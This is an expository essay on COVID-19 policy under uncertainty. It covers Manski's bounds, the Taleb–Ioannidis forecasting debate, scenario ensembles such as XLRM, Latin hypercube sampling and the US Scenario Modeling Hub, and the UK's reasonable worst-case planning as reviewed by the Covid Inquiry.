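On 16 March 2020, the Imperial College team recommended suppressing the virus, meaning driving cases down and keeping them low, rather than just slowing its spread. In *Forming COVID-19 Policy Under Uncertainty*, Manski (2020) argues that the team's report could not justify this policy, though he doesn't claim the policy was wrong. The team said it had left out economic and ethical consequences, and it assumed, without justification, what share of households would comply with each measure. Manski uses the phrase "incredible certitude" for exact predictions that rest on assumptions nobody has good reason to believe. He finds the same fault in the work of economists who combined economic and epidemic models to calculate an "optimal" lockdown.

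He would start from what the data can support. Suppose a city of one million people has tested 20,000 of them, and 4,000 were positive. If the tests are accurate, at least 4,000 people have been infected, or 0.4 per cent of the city. The infection rate is probably no higher among the untested than among the tested, since most people needed symptoms or a known contact to get a test. That puts the upper limit at 20 per cent. If 200 people have died, the infection has killed between 0.1 and 5 per cent of those who caught it. To get a single number, the city has to add another assumption, which residents can then judge for themselves.

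Manski and Francesca Molinari did a more careful version of this calculation that allowed for tests that miss infections. They calculated that by 24 April 2020, between 0.4 and 52.5 per cent of people in Illinois had been infected, and between 1.7 and 61.8 per cent in New York. Official counts of confirmed cases did not show the public how wide these ranges were.

A council might reasonably complain that it can't plan with a range from 0.4 to 52.5 per cent, and politicians may quote whichever end suits them. Manski answers that hiding the range doesn't remove the uncertainty, and that better data can narrow it. For example, the city would learn far more from testing a random sample of residents than from testing another 20,000 people with coughs.

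Manski recommends "adaptive diversification". A government that doesn't know whether suppression or a milder policy is better would assign some places at random to each. This would avoid making the same large mistake everywhere. The results would show which policy works better, and the government could then move more places to it. Manski sees no obvious case for uniform rules when nobody knows the best rule for any state, although in May 2020 the *Washington Post* called the patchwork of state reopenings "a deadly game of trial and error". He grants that American states chose their own policies and so did not produce a proper experiment, and suggests that the federal government could use incentives to encourage a more useful mix.

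Diversification works better for an investor's portfolio than for neighbouring cities. If one city reopens its bars and people commute from the next, infections spread to the second city, which suffers from a policy it didn't adopt. Comparisons between the two cities also become hard to interpret. Diversification is most convincing for measures whose effects stay local, or for places with little travel between them. It also can't protect against the danger that worried Norman and colleagues, because one region with a badly chosen policy could reinfect all the others.

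### Ioannidis and Taleb on failed forecasts

In June 2020, these disagreements led to a direct exchange between Nassim N. Taleb and John P. Ioannidis. The organisers asked both men whether COVID-19 forecasting had failed, according to the International Institute of Forecasters' *Learning from the positions of Nassim N. Taleb and John P. Ioannidis* (2020). Each side posted its answer at the same time and then replied to the other in a journal article.

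*Forecasting for COVID-19 has failed* (Ioannidis, Cripps and Tanner, 2020) lists predictions that went wrong and attributes the failures to poor data, unrealistic assumptions, secret methods and groupthink, among other causes. Some of its examples are stronger than others.

| Prediction | What they set against it | How fair the comparison is |
|---|---|---|
| Tennessee would need 15,500 hospital beds at its peak | The same model's figure days later: 1,232 | Fair: the model's figure fell by more than nine-tenths |
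| New York might need up to 140,000 hospital beds | 18,569 patients on 10 April 2020 | Doubtful: "up to" marks an upper limit |
| Mad cow disease would kill between 50 and 150,000 people in Britain | A toll close to the lower figure | Weak: the range allowed for a low toll |
| The United States would pass 200,000 COVID-19 deaths in September | Daily deaths had fallen by late June | Wrong: the country did pass 200,000 that month |

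Their most striking example was Georgia, where, they wrote, a model had predicted over 23,000 deaths within a month of reopening and only 896 people died. The model came from an online tool that compared the effects of lifting or extending restrictions, according to Massachusetts General Hospital's *New Online COVID-19 Model Reveals How Lifting or Extending Different Social-Distancing Measures* (2020). The hospital had warned that lifting restrictions gradually "over the next month" could result in that many deaths, so the month was the period for lifting restrictions, not for the deaths. The Atlanta television station 11Alive reported that the deaths would come by August, with a spike two or three months after reopening. In WSB-TV's *New research model predicts second COVID-19 wave in Georgia*, Turgay Ayer, one of the modellers, projected as many as 20,000 deaths by the end of August. The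 projection may still have been far too high, but it can't be judged by the first month's deaths.

Taleb and colleagues replied that both the forecasters and their critics were wrong. They argued that a single number is the wrong target in a fat-tailed domain, so a forecaster who happened to hit it would still have been doing bad science. They also pointed out that a forecast can be a warning. When Anthony Fauci, the US government's best-known infectious disease expert, said the country could reach 100,000 cases a day, he was describing what might happen if people did nothing.

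Ioannidis and colleagues called the attack on single-number forecasts a straw man, because serious modellers use the whole range of predictions. The statistician Andrew Gelman, in *(Some) forecasting for COVID-19 has failed* (2020), agreed with Taleb that single-number forecasts are useless and added that forecasting a whole distribution is "really hard". He also noted that one of Ioannidis's own forecasts had failed. On 9 April, Ioannidis had estimated that fewer than 40,000 Americans would die of COVID-19 that season. The recorded toll passed 120,000 by the end of June. In the journal article, Ioannidis and colleagues admit that his forecasts failed too.

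Ioannidis and colleagues also objected that the 72 epidemics Cirillo and Taleb studied were only the most famous outbreaks. Thousands of others may have killed more than 1,000 people without entering the historical record, and the list contains no epidemic that began in sub-Saharan Africa before HIV. Taleb and colleagues answered that people who study extremes select them on purpose, and that their estimate barely changed when they removed some events at random.

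Each side is right about a different quantity. Leaving small outbreaks out of the data needn't change the shape of the tail, which describes how much worse a very bad epidemic can get, but it greatly affects the estimated chance that a newly detected outbreak will become a very bad one. If historians recorded one outbreak in a hundred, and missed only small ones, the true chance is a hundredth of the chance calculated from the list. Randomly removing up to seven of the 72 listed events can't test the effect of omitting thousands of others.

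Taleb and Ioannidis agreed on more than the tone of their exchange suggests. Taleb accused Ioannidis of wanting to wait for evidence before acting, because of a March article headed "A fiasco in the making?". Ioannidis replied that he had supported lockdown in several interviews that month, when nobody could rule out tens of millions of deaths. His article with Cripps and Tanner accepts "better-safe-than-sorry" measures until scientists know more about a new disease. Taleb and colleagues accept that lockdowns can do lasting damage and restrict personal freedom too much. They see lockdowns as a result of failing to quarantine travellers early, and think they are useful only for a while. Both sides liked cheap measures such as masks, and both wanted fewer large gatherings and less travel.

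They mainly disagreed about what should happen as evidence comes in. Taleb and colleagues deny that learning about a disease makes the tail thinner, since viruses mutate and a neglected epidemic can spread out of control. Ioannidis and colleagues think extreme-value methods are useful before and early in an outbreak, but less so once there are plenty of data. Ioannidis has the better argument here, because evidence can lower the worst case for one disease even if the general pattern of pandemics stays the same. If a new infection might kill anywhere from 0.1 to 10 per cent of those who catch it, a city of a million people has to consider 100,000 deaths. If good studies then show that it kills at most 1 per cent, the worst case falls to 10,000, although the city should still allow for a deadlier variant.

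### Catastrophes on both sides of the decision

A year of closures can cause disasters of its own, though an early travel ban may do little harm. Ioannidis and colleagues argue that anyone who plans for extreme death tolls from COVID-19 should also consider extreme harm from the response. They cite a projection that prolonged lockdown could cause 1.4 million extra tuberculosis deaths between 2020 and 2025, and they fear that measles will return where vaccination stops. Taleb had compared precaution to buying fire insurance, and they answered that a long lockdown might be like paying more for the insurance than the house is worth.

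Taleb and colleagues reply that the proper comparison is with an uncontrolled epidemic. Hospitals in Lombardy and New York were so full that other patients lost their places, and diners in Sweden stayed away from restaurants without any lockdown. Ending a closure does not bring back all the business it appears to have destroyed. This correction is important, but it covers only the harm that the virus would have caused anyway. A government still has to estimate how much harm its own measures add, and that estimate may be as uncertain as the forecast of deaths.

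Tuberculosis and measles are a deeper problem for the argument from ruin, because they are contagious too. Cirillo and Taleb's own list includes two measles outbreaks in the Democratic Republic of Congo and one in Fiji. If a contagious disease justifies drastic precautions regardless of the harm they do, one official can demand closures to stop the coronavirus, and another can demand that clinics and schools stay open to keep vaccination going. A rule against every action that might end in catastrophe forbids both policies and also forbids doing nothing.

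Norman and colleagues have a partial defence, since they limit their rule to threats that multiply through a whole system and could end in ruin. The rule favours a temporary travel ban over a risk of extinction because only the ban can be reversed. It gives much less guidance on whether to keep schools shut for a third month, when both choices do lasting harm and neither threatens humanity's survival. A government facing such a choice has to compare the size and likelihood of the harms, however roughly. Ioannidis and colleagues ask whether to prepare for an event with a 0.1 per cent or a 0.001 per cent chance, and at what price. Taleb and colleagues say that averages are useless for such comparisons, but Cirillo and Taleb calculated a finite average by taking the size of the world's population into account. A planner can use that kind of estimate, with great caution and a wide margin.

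The people a closure harms, such as a waiter who loses his job or a patient whose cancer operation is postponed, are also easier to identify than the people it saves, who never find out that they would have caught the virus. Ioannidis and colleagues would reduce the burden on everyone else by concentrating on nursing homes, where about half of the deaths in Europe and the United States had occurred, and on infections inside hospitals. They think strict hygiene and intensive testing there might prevent 70 per cent of deaths without large-scale disruption. That estimate seems to assume almost perfect protection, but care workers can bring the virus to work when infections are high in the city where they live.

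Taleb and colleagues answer that old people are identifiable victims too, and that each generation owes its parents protection. This is a good reason not to let the disease spread among old people, but it doesn't settle who should pay to prevent that. A government that closes restaurants to protect the whole city can pay the staff from taxes, so that waiters don't bear the cost alone. The January note concedes that reducing travel "will cost something" but does not discuss who should pay.

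## Building a set of plausible futures

A government comparing a long closure with the epidemic it might prevent has to test both in the same set of futures, including some in which the closure does more harm than anyone expects. The council's three futures are too crude for this because they differ only in one number, R. A fuller set also varies how people react, how many nurses fall ill, and anything else that could change which plan works best. Analysts list the parts of the problem, give each uncertain factor a range, choose combinations from those ranges, and test every plan in each one.

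### Listing the parts of the problem

RAND's checklist for the first step is called XLRM. *Reopening California* (Nascimento de Lima, Lempert and colleagues, 2021) used it to test rules for lifting the state's restrictions while people were getting vaccinated. The easiest place to start is with the decisions, which RAND calls levers.

| Letter | Meaning | The city's bed plan | The California study |
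|---|---|---|---|
| L | Levers: what the planner can decide | beds to staff now, whether to equip the hall | 78 rules for tightening and relaxing restrictions |
| M | Measures: the outcomes that matter | patients without a bed, idle beds, cancelled operations | deaths, days under restrictions, lost income |
| X | Uncertain factors outside the planner's control | how fast the infection spreads, how people react, nurses off sick | how well vaccines stop transmission, how people behave once vaccinated, new variants |
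| R | Relationships: the models that link the rest | the formula for exponential growth | an epidemic model and an economic model |

The R in XLRM has nothing to do with the reproduction number.

California's levers were rules rather than fixed timetables because nobody could foresee how the epidemic would unfold. Each rule set a restriction level from 1 (none) to 6 (stay at home) by multiplying the number of infected people per thousand by a "level of caution" and adding 1, with the result capped at 6. With a caution of 5, which roughly matches California's real threshold, the strictest level begins when one person in 1,000 is infected. With a caution of 0.5, it begins at one in 100. Some rules kept the same caution throughout, while others lowered it on a set date or as vaccination spread.

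The choice of measures limits what the analysis can find. The California model counts only deaths from COVID-19, so it leaves out a cancer patient who dies because a hospital full of COVID-19 patients postponed their operation.

Whether something is a lever or an uncertainty depends on who is planning. In *Scenario design for infectious disease projections*, Runge, Shea and colleagues (2024) point out that a vaccine recommendation is a decision for the CDC but an uncertainty for a hospital. The list of uncertainties should also extend beyond the disease. *Contributing to health system resilience during pandemics via purchasing and supply strategies* treats export restrictions and factory capacity as uncertain, since either could leave a hospital without ventilators.

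### Setting the ranges

Data can narrow the plausible ranges of some model inputs. Nascimento de Lima and colleagues fitted their epidemic model to California's deaths from March to December 2020 and drew 100 sets of values for 42 inputs, all consistent with those deaths. The death data contained little information about how long immunity would last or how people would behave once vaccinated, so the team set wide ranges for those factors separately.

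When a model's inputs have been estimated, Runge and colleagues suggest using the ends of an 80 to 95 per cent confidence interval to describe current knowledge, and more extreme values to prepare for surprises. Modellers can use surveys or expert opinion for inputs that have no estimates, and some vary them by a conventional amount. *The impact of human behavioral adaptation stratified by immune status*, a study of COVID-19 in South Korea, varied inputs without reliable data by 25 per cent either way.

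A convention like that gives a factor the same range however little anyone knows about it. If the city's advisers allow 25 per cent either side of an R of 1.5, their highest value is 1.875 and their worst future has about 4,300 patients. This leaves out the future with 6,400 patients, which some of the advisers thought plausible. Software won't necessarily detect the mistake. *OSeMOSYS-RDM* presents an energy planning tool that samples evenly within whatever ranges the user enters and doesn't check whether they suit the decision.

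### Choosing combinations

Ten factors with ten possible values each give ten billion combinations, far too many to run. Choosing combinations purely at random can leave large gaps, so many analysts use Latin hypercube sampling. To choose *n* futures, they cut each factor's range into *n* equal slices, take one value from each slice, and shuffle each factor's values before combining them into futures. Each slice of a factor's range then appears in exactly one future.

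Suppose the council wants four futures. R could range from 1.2 to 2.0 before anyone reacts, people might cut their contacts by up to 40 per cent, and up to 20 per cent of nurses might be off sick, which would close the same share of beds. As before, the city starts with 100 patients and each round of infection takes five days.

| Future | R if nobody reacts | Cut in contacts | Nurses off sick | Patients after 30 days | 1,100 beds | 600 beds, plus the hall |
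|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.3 | 25% | 17% | 86 | enough | enough |
| B | 1.5 | 5% | 7% | 837 | enough | enough |
| C | 1.7 | 35% | 2% | 182 | enough | enough |
| D | 1.9 | 15% | 12% | 1,774 | 806 short | enough |

A full grid with four values for each of three factors would need 64 futures. Four random draws would cover all four slices of a given factor only about 9 per cent of the time. The method's main attraction is its efficiency. *Mathematical Modelling of COVID-19 Transmission in Kenya* notes that it needs fewer samples than simple random sampling for the same accuracy.

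The flexible plan works in all four futures, but it can fail in others. If R is 1.9, people cut their contacts by only 5 per cent and 17 per cent of nurses are off sick, the city will have 3,458 patients and 2,158 usable beds. Each of those values is in the table, but no row combines them. Latin hypercube sampling covers the range of each factor but can still miss a combination that makes the plan fail. Drawing more samples helps, and so does adding the worst combinations of extreme values by hand.

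Real studies use many more. According to *Modeling for COVID-19 college reopening decisions*, Cornell University's modellers ran 2,000 combinations when the university was deciding whether to bring students back in 2020. Nascimento de Lima and colleagues chose 200 combinations of their deeply uncertain factors and paired each with all 100 sets of fitted values, which made 20,000 futures. They ran all 78 rules in every future, for 1.56 million runs.

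Running every plan in the same futures separates the effect of the plan from the effect of luck. Suppose a city would have 50 deaths in a mild future and 500 in a severe one if it closed, and 100 and 1,000 if it stayed open. Closing saves 50 lives in the mild future and 500 in the severe one. Someone who sees only the ranges, 50 to 500 and 100 to 1,000, can't rule out that closing causes 400 more deaths, because they might be comparing a severe future for the closed city with a mild one for the open city.

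In *Robust Scenario Interpretation from Multi-model Prediction Efforts*, Lu and Srivastava (2022) worked with epidemic projections from modelling teams that reported a separate range of outcomes for each policy. They matched the outcomes by rank, worst with worst and best with best. This works if anything that makes the epidemic worse under one policy also makes it worse under the other. They widened the resulting range to allow for models where this is not true.

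### Many runs in place of one best model

Lempert (2002), in *A New Decision Sciences for Complex Systems*, argues that putting the same computing time into improving one model is often a poor way to use models of complex systems, because they don't contain the kind of information that predict-then-act requires. A simulation of people reacting to a disease and to one another can show many ways an epidemic could unfold, but it can't establish which will happen. An analyst who keeps only the best-fitting version loses most of what the simulation could have shown.

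Lempert instead treats the runs as experiments, as Bankes had proposed, and reasons inductively from the whole series. If a policy does well across runs with widely varying assumptions, that is evidence in its favour, even if no single run is a credible prediction. Lempert demonstrated this on climate change, looking for a strategy that would combine support for new technology with emissions cuts and adjust both over time.

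The argument is weaker where forecasters can test a model against outcomes, as they could with forecasts of COVID-19 deaths a few weeks ahead. In such cases, it makes sense to find out which models predict accurately. Running one model a million times also repeats that model's errors.

Bankes's *Robust policy analysis for complex open systems* describes a car maker that had to choose among six new products, at a cost of about a billion dollars. One product did best under the company's standard assumptions, but those were assumptions about fuel prices, exchange rates and tastes over the next seven to twelve years, and each product's supporters had their own story about the future. Bankes's team joined the departments' separate models into a program that generated scenarios, and mapped where each product did well or badly. No product was best everywhere. Staff from engineering, marketing and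 finance could then point to the part of the map that worried them, which was more productive than arguing about whose forecast was right.

An exploratory ensemble like this one shows where plans succeed and fail. A multi-model ensemble instead guards against the risk that a single model has the wrong structure. How analysts pool its results depends on why they think the models disagree. Suppose one model puts the city's need between 250 and 350 beds, and another puts it between 6,000 and 6,800. If the models are noisy estimates of the same quantity, analysts can reasonably average the ends of their ranges, which gives 3,125 to 3,575. If they are rival theories, that average describes a future both models rule out. Analysts should then average the probabilities, giving half the weight to each range and almost none to the gap between them. Statisticians call this a linear opinion pool. It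 preserves the disagreement, which a council needs to see when deciding whether to equip a hall.

### Seventeen models of one county

In *Multiple models for outbreak decision support in the face of uncertainty*, Shea, Borchering and colleagues (2023) tested how much modellers have to agree on. In the spring of 2020 they made up a typical American county of 100,000 people, with 180 reported COVID-19 cases and six deaths by 15 May. They asked 16 research groups, using 17 models, what would happen over the next six months under four policies for non-essential workplaces. Each group gave a probability distribution for infections, deaths, the peak number of people in hospital, the chance of a new outbreak, and the number of days workplaces stayed closed.

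The groups did the work twice. After the first round, they saw each other's results without names attached and discussed them with an independent facilitator. They had disagreed partly because they defined "days closed" differently. Some had counted from the first stay-at-home order and others from the start of the projection. One policy would have reopened workplaces once cases fell to 1 per cent of their peak. In several of the models cases never fell that far, so the organisers raised the figure to 5 per cent.

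| Policy | Median infections | Median days closed |
|---|---|---|
| Stay closed for six months | 8,527 | 184 |
| Reopen when cases fall below 5 per cent of their peak | about 16,400 | 129 |
| Reopen two weeks after the peak | about 26,000 | 96 |
| Reopen at once | 48,100 | 0 |

The models' estimates of infections after immediate reopening ranged widely, and a single model typically captured less than half the spread of the pooled results. Yet immediate reopening ranked worst for infections in every model. The models also mostly ranked the policies in the same order on the other health measures, though less consistently for the chance of a new outbreak.

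To choose between policies, it can be enough for models to agree on how the policies rank. If policy A leads to fewer deaths than policy B in every model, and deaths are all that matters, the choice is A whichever model is right, so nobody has to settle whether A saves 50 lives or 500. The same holds for people with different beliefs. The IPCC, the United Nations' panel on climate science, notes in an assessment that groups can often agree on what to do without agreeing on the reasons.

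The county's officials had a harder choice because the ranking of the policies reversed when they looked at days closed. Staying closed was best for health but kept workplaces closed the longest, and no policy in between gave nearly the same protection with far fewer days closed. Going by the medians, keeping workplaces closed for 55 more days than under the 5 per cent rule prevented about 7,900 infections. Whether that is worth it depends on the size of the benefit, which the models disagreed about. A hospital can't work out from the ranking how much to prepare either. For that, Shea and colleagues used the pooled probabilities, which gave a county with 200 hospital beds an 11 per cent chance of running out if it stayed closed and a 34 per cent chance if it reopened two weeks after the peak.

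Shea and colleagues had not expected the models to agree so well on the order, given how little anyone knew then about the effect of closures. But some agreement was likely, because closing workplaces for longer will reduce infections in nearly any model where people infect each other at work. Comparing school closures with office closures would have been a tougher test, but the study couldn't include it because the organisers told every group to assume that schools stayed closed.

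The projections were later compared with deaths in 84 real counties of similar size that had kept stay-at-home orders in place. The median county reported 48 deaths, while the pooled projection was 73. The middle half of the counties had between 27 and 71 deaths, well inside the projected range of 12 to 228. The wide projection was therefore reasonable for planning, though the comparison covers only the policy of keeping stay-at-home orders in place.

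### Four scenarios at a time

The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, which began in December 2020, built partly on the county study. It asked teams for projections months ahead, and four to nine teams took part in each of the first 16 rounds, according to *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response* (Howerton, Contamin and colleagues, 2023). Most rounds combined two factors, each at two levels, to make four scenarios. In September 2021, for example, the factors were whether children aged 5 to 11 would get the vaccine and whether a new variant would appear.

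Runge and colleagues sorted the hub's first 17 rounds by the pair of factors each one crossed. Three rounds crossed two decisions, eight crossed two uncertainties, and six, including the one on childhood vaccination, crossed a decision with an uncertainty. They consider this last design the most useful for a decision-maker because it shows whether the better choice depends on the uncertain factor. The better choice stayed the same in all six rounds. They call this a relief for decision-makers, but wonder whether the hub had picked the uncertainties that mattered most.

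Two factors at two levels leave out a lot. With only a high and a low value for each factor, nobody can see whether something changes abruptly in between. Each added factor doubles the number of scenarios, so ten factors would need 1,024. The organisers sometimes merged factors to keep the number down. In early 2021 they combined social distancing, masks and vaccine supply into one optimistic package and one pessimistic one, so readers could not tell how much of the difference came from masks.

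More worryingly, no scenario in the Omicron round of December 2021 combined high transmissibility with strong immune evasion, the case a cautious hospital manager would most want to see. The organisers paired high transmissibility with weak immune evasion, and low transmissibility with strong immune evasion, which was a sensible way to represent two rival explanations of Omicron's rapid spread.

The other gap was variants that the scenarios had not allowed for, which made seven of the 14 published rounds outdated, on average 22 weeks after the projections began. From March 2022 the hub included a hypothetical variant among the factors, though its projections still did better in some waves than in others.

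The hub used up to nine models and usually four futures, while the California study used one epidemic model and 20,000 futures. A government with enough time and money would want many models and many futures. But just designing a round of the hub's scenarios took a median of 32.5 days, so a council that must decide this week will probably have to use one simple model and vary it as widely as it can.

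### How a set of futures can mislead

Seventeen models that agree can all be wrong for the same reason. Shea's groups all assumed that nobody traced contacts, so their agreement isn't evidence about a county with contact tracing. The hub gave its teams guidelines on how well vaccines worked and often set limits on how quickly immunity would fade. *Characterising information gains and losses when collecting multiple epidemic model outputs* describes similar shared assumptions at the hub's European counterpart. Organisers set common assumptions so that they can compare the models, but this also makes the models' errors correlated.

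If nine models make independent errors of similar size, averaging their results cuts the typical error by two thirds. If the errors of any two models instead have a correlation of 0.5, averaging cuts it by only about a quarter, and adding another hundred models would barely reduce it further.

Models that share a mistake all miss on the same side at the same time, as seems to have happened in the Delta wave of summer 2021. The hub's scenarios had covered most estimates of how infectious Delta was, but the pooled projections missed the timing and size of the wave. Howerton and colleagues suspect that protection from vaccines faded faster than expected, that Delta differed from earlier variants in other ways, and that people changed their behaviour when cases were low. To find a shared mistake earlier, a planner can ask each team to list its assumptions, as Shea and colleagues did, and have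 the teams change any that appear on every list.

A range of futures is clearly too narrow when reality falls outside it. In one of the hub's rounds, more people got vaccinated than in either scenario, and in another, fewer did. Planners need an earlier sign, and one is that a plan passes every test comfortably. When that happens, Bankes recommends looking for harder futures, by computer search or by asking people to imagine what would make the plan fail.

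Even a good set of runs can produce a misleading chart. Modellers usually summarise epidemic projections by working out the average or the middle range of all the runs for each day separately, then joining up the results. Juul, Græsbøll and colleagues (2020), in *Fixed-time descriptive statistics underestimate extremes of epidemic curve ensembles*, found that this method hides the projections' peaks. For example, if the city has three runs that differ only in when the wave arrives, the curve of daily averages will have a lower peak than any of them.

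| | Week 4 | Week 5 | Week 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 6,000 | 900 | 900 |
| Run 2 | 900 | 6,000 | 900 |
| Run 3 | 900 | 900 | 6,000 |
| Average | 2,600 | 2,600 | 2,600 |

The flexible plan's 2,600 beds seem just sufficient, but they fall 3,400 short in every run. Juul and colleagues found the same fault in projections they had helped to make for Denmark. Of 500 runs that assumed Danes would stop social distancing, 67 per cent peaked above the 75th percentile for the day of their peak. The solution is to record each run's peak before summarising, or to count the runs in which hospitals stay above a given load for a given number of days.

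A single summary number can hide bad runs as well. *Uncertainty quantification and sensitivity analysis of COVID-19 exit strategies* compares four ways out of lockdown. Contact tracing had the best chance of keeping intensive care within its capacity of 109 beds per million people, but it was also more likely than two of the others to exceed 400 patients per million. A planner who looked only at the chance of staying within capacity would choose contact tracing without seeing that risk.

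Many models also hold behaviour fixed. In the city's worst future, R stays at 2 for a month and hospitals fill with 6,400 patients, but nobody changes their behaviour. If people instead cut their contacts by 40 per cent when the number of patients reaches 800 on day 15, the city will have about 1,400 patients on day 30. Holding behaviour fixed can also distort the comparison between plans. If frightened residents would have stayed at home anyway, the model overstates how many infections a closure order prevents. A sign of this problem is that projected cases rise or fall sharply while the number of contacts per person stays constant. The planner should ask for a second set of runs in which people react, and check whether the plans still rank in the same order.

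The last mistake is to treat the share of runs in which a plan fails as the probability that it will fail. If everything except R is fixed and all the nurses are at work, the flexible plan runs out of beds when R exceeds about 1.72. If an analyst samples R evenly between 1.2 and 2.0, the plan fails in 35 per cent of runs. If a colleague instead samples the doubling time evenly from 5 to 19 days, which covers the same futures, the plan fails in only 10 per cent. Neither knows more about the infection than the other, and the percentages differ only because they sampled different inputs evenly.

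According to Runge and colleagues, analysts can turn a set of futures into a forecast only if the set covers all the important uncertainty and someone says how likely each scenario is. The county study's 11 and 34 per cent depend on a judgement of this kind, because Shea and colleagues gave all 16 groups equal weight. Equal weighting is fair when nobody knows which group is best, but a hospital manager who uses the numbers should know that it was a choice.

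## Deciding which worst cases to plan for

The council's worst future has 6,400 patients after 30 days because its most pessimistic adviser put R at 2. A more pessimistic adviser could choose 2.5, which gives about 24,400 patients, or 3, which gives 72,900. People can always imagine a worse case, so a planner who includes bad futures needs a rule for how bad a case to plan for.

British governments have used such a rule, the reasonable worst case, for well over a decade. The pandemic tested it hard, and a public inquiry with the power to compel evidence has since examined how it worked.

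### The British rule

UK officials write a reasonable worst case for each national risk, such as a flood or a pandemic, and leave out highly unlikely extremes, according to the UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026). The *Module 1 report* (2024) by Heather Hallett, who chairs the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, sets out the criteria officials used before the Covid-19 pandemic.

A scenario had to meet a minimum likelihood. In 2014 and 2016, officials left out any risk with less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of happening at least once in five years, or roughly 1 in 100,000 a year. In 2019 the limit was 1 in 100,000 over one to two years, which is about the same or slightly looser. A scenario also had to be informative and represent the consequences of similar events, so that a plan for it would work for them too.

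Setting a minimum likelihood stops planners from adding ever worse cases, and choosing representative cases keeps the number of plans manageable. But both require knowledge that planners often lack. Nobody can say with confidence whether a pandemic twice as deadly as any on record has a 1 in 10,000 or a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of occurring within five years. The probability also depends on how broadly officials define the event, because "a pandemic" is far more likely than "a pandemic that kills 750,000 people in Britain".

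The likelihood of any pandemic is easy to confuse with the likelihood of the worst case. When Matt Hancock became health secretary in 2018, a briefing note gave him a 3 per cent annual likelihood and 750,000 deaths in the same sentence. The 3 per cent came from counting the three pandemics of the twentieth century, whatever their severity, while the 750,000 deaths were for the worst case. Epidemics are also fat-tailed, so the cases excluded as too unlikely may account for much of the expected harm.

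### 820,000 deaths or 200

Before 2020, officials wrote only two reasonable worst cases for human infectious disease. "Casualties" here means people harmed but not killed.

| Assessment | Pandemic influenza | New infectious disease |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 750,000 deaths, half the population ill | 200 deaths, 2,000 casualties |
| 2016 | 750,000 deaths, half the population ill | 101 to 1,000 deaths, 2,000 to 10,000 casualties |
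| 2019 | 820,000 deaths, half the population ill | 200 deaths, 2,000 casualties |

The 2019 figure for influenza is the number of deaths if 32.8 million people fall ill and 2.5 per cent of them die. Between 0.5 and 1 per cent of COVID-19 cases were fatal, according to the Inquiry's second report, *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* (Hallett, 2025). At that rate, 32.8 million cases would lead to between 164,000 and 328,000 deaths, which is between the two scenarios.

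The scenarios also made different assumptions about the response, so officials were not comparing like with like. For influenza, they assumed no response, because they could not predict how well countermeasures would work against an unknown virus. For a new disease, they took their figures from the 2002–03 outbreak of SARS, an earlier coronavirus, and assumed that basic contact tracing would contain the new disease.

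The government's expert committee on dangerous pathogens had been more careful in 2013, when it called an outbreak of a new disease likely but declined to estimate its size. Hallett finds that the health department made a significant error in relying on SARS alone, because this led planners to believe that a disease other than influenza would not spread well enough to cause a pandemic. Officials also wrote repeatedly between 2008 and 2019 that the department had a national plan for SARS. The Inquiry asked for it and received only interim plans from two health agencies, one of them an internal document about MERS. Hallett is not satisfied that a UK-wide plan ever existed.

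Influenza is a poor model for a coronavirus, although planners expected it to represent every pandemic. People with influenza infect others within two or three days, and many have no symptoms, so contact tracing is less effective than it is against SARS, where it can be one of the main measures. A country that planned only for influenza had little reason to build a large system for testing and tracing, and in 2020 Britain's was far too small.

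Several witnesses called COVID-19 a "black swan", meaning a catastrophe that nobody could reasonably have foreseen. Hallett disagrees, because SARS and MERS had appeared within the previous two decades. Hindsight makes this judgement easier, and she accepts that experts across the Western world considered influenza the greatest danger. But even without predicting COVID-19, officials could have asked what would happen if something like SARS spread as easily as influenza.

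### Which faults come from planning for the worst

Hallett identifies five major flaws in British risk assessment. Most come from using a single scenario that includes no response, or from habits that would spoil a forecast just as easily.

| Flaw | Example | Main source |
|---|---|---|
| Officials relied on a single scenario and on its likelihood | They let influenza stand for all pandemics | Using one scenario |
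| They planned to cope with illness, not to prevent it | They took it as given that half the population would fall ill | Leaving out any response |
| They neglected knock-on effects | They had not assessed what a lockdown would cost | Leaving out any response, and ranking cases by illness and death |
| They neglected long-term risks and vulnerable people | The influenza assessment had only a short section on vulnerable groups | Working with national totals, as forecasters also may |
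| They did not connect risks to what the country could do | They did not plan for testing and tracing on a large scale | Separating assessment from planning, which would weaken a forecast too |

Hancock told the Inquiry that the government's risk register assumed large numbers of people would fall ill and mentioned no way to prevent this. Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, "half" agreed. He thought officials had paid too little attention to stopping a pandemic, but that it was also sensible to have a practical plan for when all else fails. This seems fair, because an unmitigated scenario provides a baseline for measuring what each countermeasure achieves, and mortuary managers may need it. Planning only for that scenario does harm, because planners then prepare to treat and bury people whose infections they might have prevented.

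Mark Walport, then the government's chief scientific adviser, told the prime minister in October 2013 that officials used the assessment well to handle emergencies but only inconsistently to prevent them. He raised the point with the Cabinet Office twice more in 2014. In 2017 the board overseeing the next assessment agreed that supporting decisions about prevention was "admirable", but did not want this to make the document less agile.

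Worst-case planning has one fault of its own. Planners have to rank outcomes to identify the worst, and British officials ranked pandemics mainly by illness and death. A milder disease that keeps schools shut for a year might do more harm overall, but it would not be the worst case on that scale. In April 2022, a UK-wide board of officials noted that there was still no full assessment of the risks of measures such as lockdown. Those measures partly accounted for a 25 per cent fall in GDP between February and April 2020. Forecasters also have to choose what to measure, but someone who plans only for the worst case never looks at the cases ranked below it.

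### Whether more scenarios would cost too much

Katharine Hammond ran the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, the Cabinet Office unit that produced the assessments, from 2016 to 2020. She told the Inquiry that nobody could reasonably plan for everything. Her unit used its scenarios to identify the capabilities the country needed, and expected to adapt those capabilities quickly if something else happened. She said the unit "did not realistically have the capacity" to write several scenarios for a pandemic.

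With three levels of severity, three routes of transmission and two age groups at risk, officials would have 18 pandemics to plan for, on top of floods, power cuts and terrorist attacks. Each pandemic scenario would need figures that hospitals, schools and local councils could use, and 18 shallow scenarios might prepare the country less well than a single good one.

However, officials don't need a separate plan for each scenario. If they plan by capability, as Hammond said they did, another scenario adds little work unless it calls for something the country lacks, and then the extra work is worthwhile. Even a page about a coronavirus that spread like influenza would probably have pointed to mass testing.

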